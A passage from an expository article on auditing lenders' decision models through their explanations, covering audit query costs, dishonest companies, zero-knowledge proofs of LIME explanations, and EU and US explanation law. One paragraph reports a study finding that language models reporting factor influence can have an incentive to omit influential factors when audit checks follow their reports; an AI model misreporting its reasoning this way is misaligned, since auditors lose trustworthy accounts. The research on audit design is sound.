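| Data and feature | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that use the feature | Queries with paths | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
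| Adult, sex | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, sex | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

These reductions are large, but every tree in the experiment used the feature. The auditor would have to explore all the branches to conclude that a tree doesn't use it, which can take about as many queries as there are nodes. The method also counts a feature as used as soon as it appears on a path, even though a tree can split on sex and reach the same decision either way.

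None of these guarantees covers neural networks. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of many flat pieces, and one counterfactual describes only the piece nearest to the person. Even if the person's profile and the counterfactual have the same zip code, the network may use zip code on other pieces of the boundary.

### Trusting an explanation and checking it

The two results are compatible because the auditor in XAudit uses explanations as evidence about the model, while Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor tries to determine whether the explanations are true. An auditor must check this when the company has a stake in the outcome, because the company can supply reassuring explanations for an unfair model.

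Yadav and colleagues also consider dishonest companies. If a company answers every query with a model other than the one it really uses, the auditor can't detect this from the answers, so they suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If only the explanations are in doubt, the auditor can test them, but this may take more queries than the explanations save. Suppose a company claims that 98% of the people in a box get the same decision. By the bound they use, the auditor needs about 18,400 profiles from that one box to check the figure to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Searching for a feature that changes 1% of decisions takes about 300 random pairs and no explanations. They conclude that an auditor who expects lies should ignore the anchors and test the decisions directly.

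Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. An outsider can confirm with one query that the second profile gets the opposite decision, but showing that no closer profile also gets it can be computationally hard. The one-query audit of a linear model relies on the second profile being the nearest one with the opposite decision, and Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods don't guarantee finding the nearest one.

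Their theory also shows why the guarantee matters. For decision trees of unlimited depth, a box in which everyone gets the same decision is informative, but a box in which only 99% of people do is not, because the exceptions could be anywhere in it. A counterfactual is informative if it is the nearest one, since everyone closer to the applicant must then get the original decision. Otherwise, it only establishes the decision for one other profile. So the most informative explanations for an applicant include a guarantee about a whole region, which is the part an outsider finds hardest to verify.

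An auditor who can run only a limited number of checks also has to decide which factors to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies this for language models that report how much each factor influenced their answer. If the auditor chooses checks based on the report, a model can have an incentive to leave out an influential factor. Choosing a small share of the checks independently of the report removes that incentive, and experiments with five language models were consistent with this. In a loan audit, the auditor would use some queries to test the influence of sex or race even if the lender's explanations never mention them.

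### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography can replace some of the trust an applicant must place in the lender. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of zero-knowledge proof as FairProof to LIME. With each decision, the applicant receives a proof that LIME produces the explanation from the model weights the lender committed to. The lender can also commit to LIME's settings, such as the kernel width. Both sides contribute a random number to the sampling, so the lender can't pick altered copies of the applicant's data that suit it.

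With 300 altered copies and networks with two hidden layers of 16 units each, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. Far from the decision boundary, all the copies may get the same decision, which leaves the explanation empty. A variant therefore first moves to a nearby point on the other side of the boundary, and its proofs took almost five minutes.

The proof guarantees that the lender followed the procedure, but not that LIME's linear model describes the network well. It also can't rule out that the lender trained the network to produce harmless-looking explanations. Ruling that out would require a further proof about the training.

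A company can also prove claims about its decisions instead of its explanations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which a model's owner certifies statistical claims to a sceptical party. Statistical parity reduces to four measured frequencies and equalised odds to eight.

### What access would remove the obstacle

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data, but they leave open exactly what access is needed. For checking local loss, it may be enough to let the auditor choose the queries. The anchor example takes 18,400 profiles whether the box holds one person in ten or one in a billion, because the auditor makes up the profiles instead of waiting for such people to apply. For this to work, the company has to state the region and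 the auditor has to know what realistic people in it look like, which is difficult with many features.

Recent evidence suggests that an outsider can learn a lot about a network by querying it. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator and query access carried out whole audits of clinical prediction networks without the model files. It chose a reference case, searched for departures from it, and measured and described them. A few lines of code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. The language model also reported the networks' noise and training artefacts as faithfully as the patterns the researchers had planted, so someone still had to judge which findings mattered.

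Some checks require the network's weights. No finite number of queries can prove that a network never uses sex as an input, but an auditor who sees that all the first-layer weights on that input are zero can be sure of it. The weights also let an auditor confirm how far a linear formula extends or how quickly the slope can change. Without them, an applicant would have to trust the lender on these points as well.

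### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to explanation for people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, its practical effect will probably be limited, partly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an equivalent right.

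It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 of the AI Act yet. Austria's social affairs ministry gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). That is still the general date in *Article 113*, and lawmakers have not postponed Article 86 itself. But it applies only to high-risk systems on a list that covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk now take effect on 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), systems already in use before then generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly.

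In the United States, lenders must tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision, as Filom and colleagues explain. New York City's hiring law requires a bias audit, which tests outcomes, not reasons. An auditor could not calculate a local loss for a list of main factors or for the "main elements" of a decision, because neither specifies a region or a rule. A company could meet both disclosure duties with explanations that outsiders cannot test in the way Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg propose.

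EU law gives one regulator the kind of access they call for. Under the amended Act, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them, appoint independent auditors, and fine companies that supply misleading information. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. They do not cover a bank's own credit network. National bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain documentation about such a system through their country's market surveillance authority, which can request it from the company if necessary.
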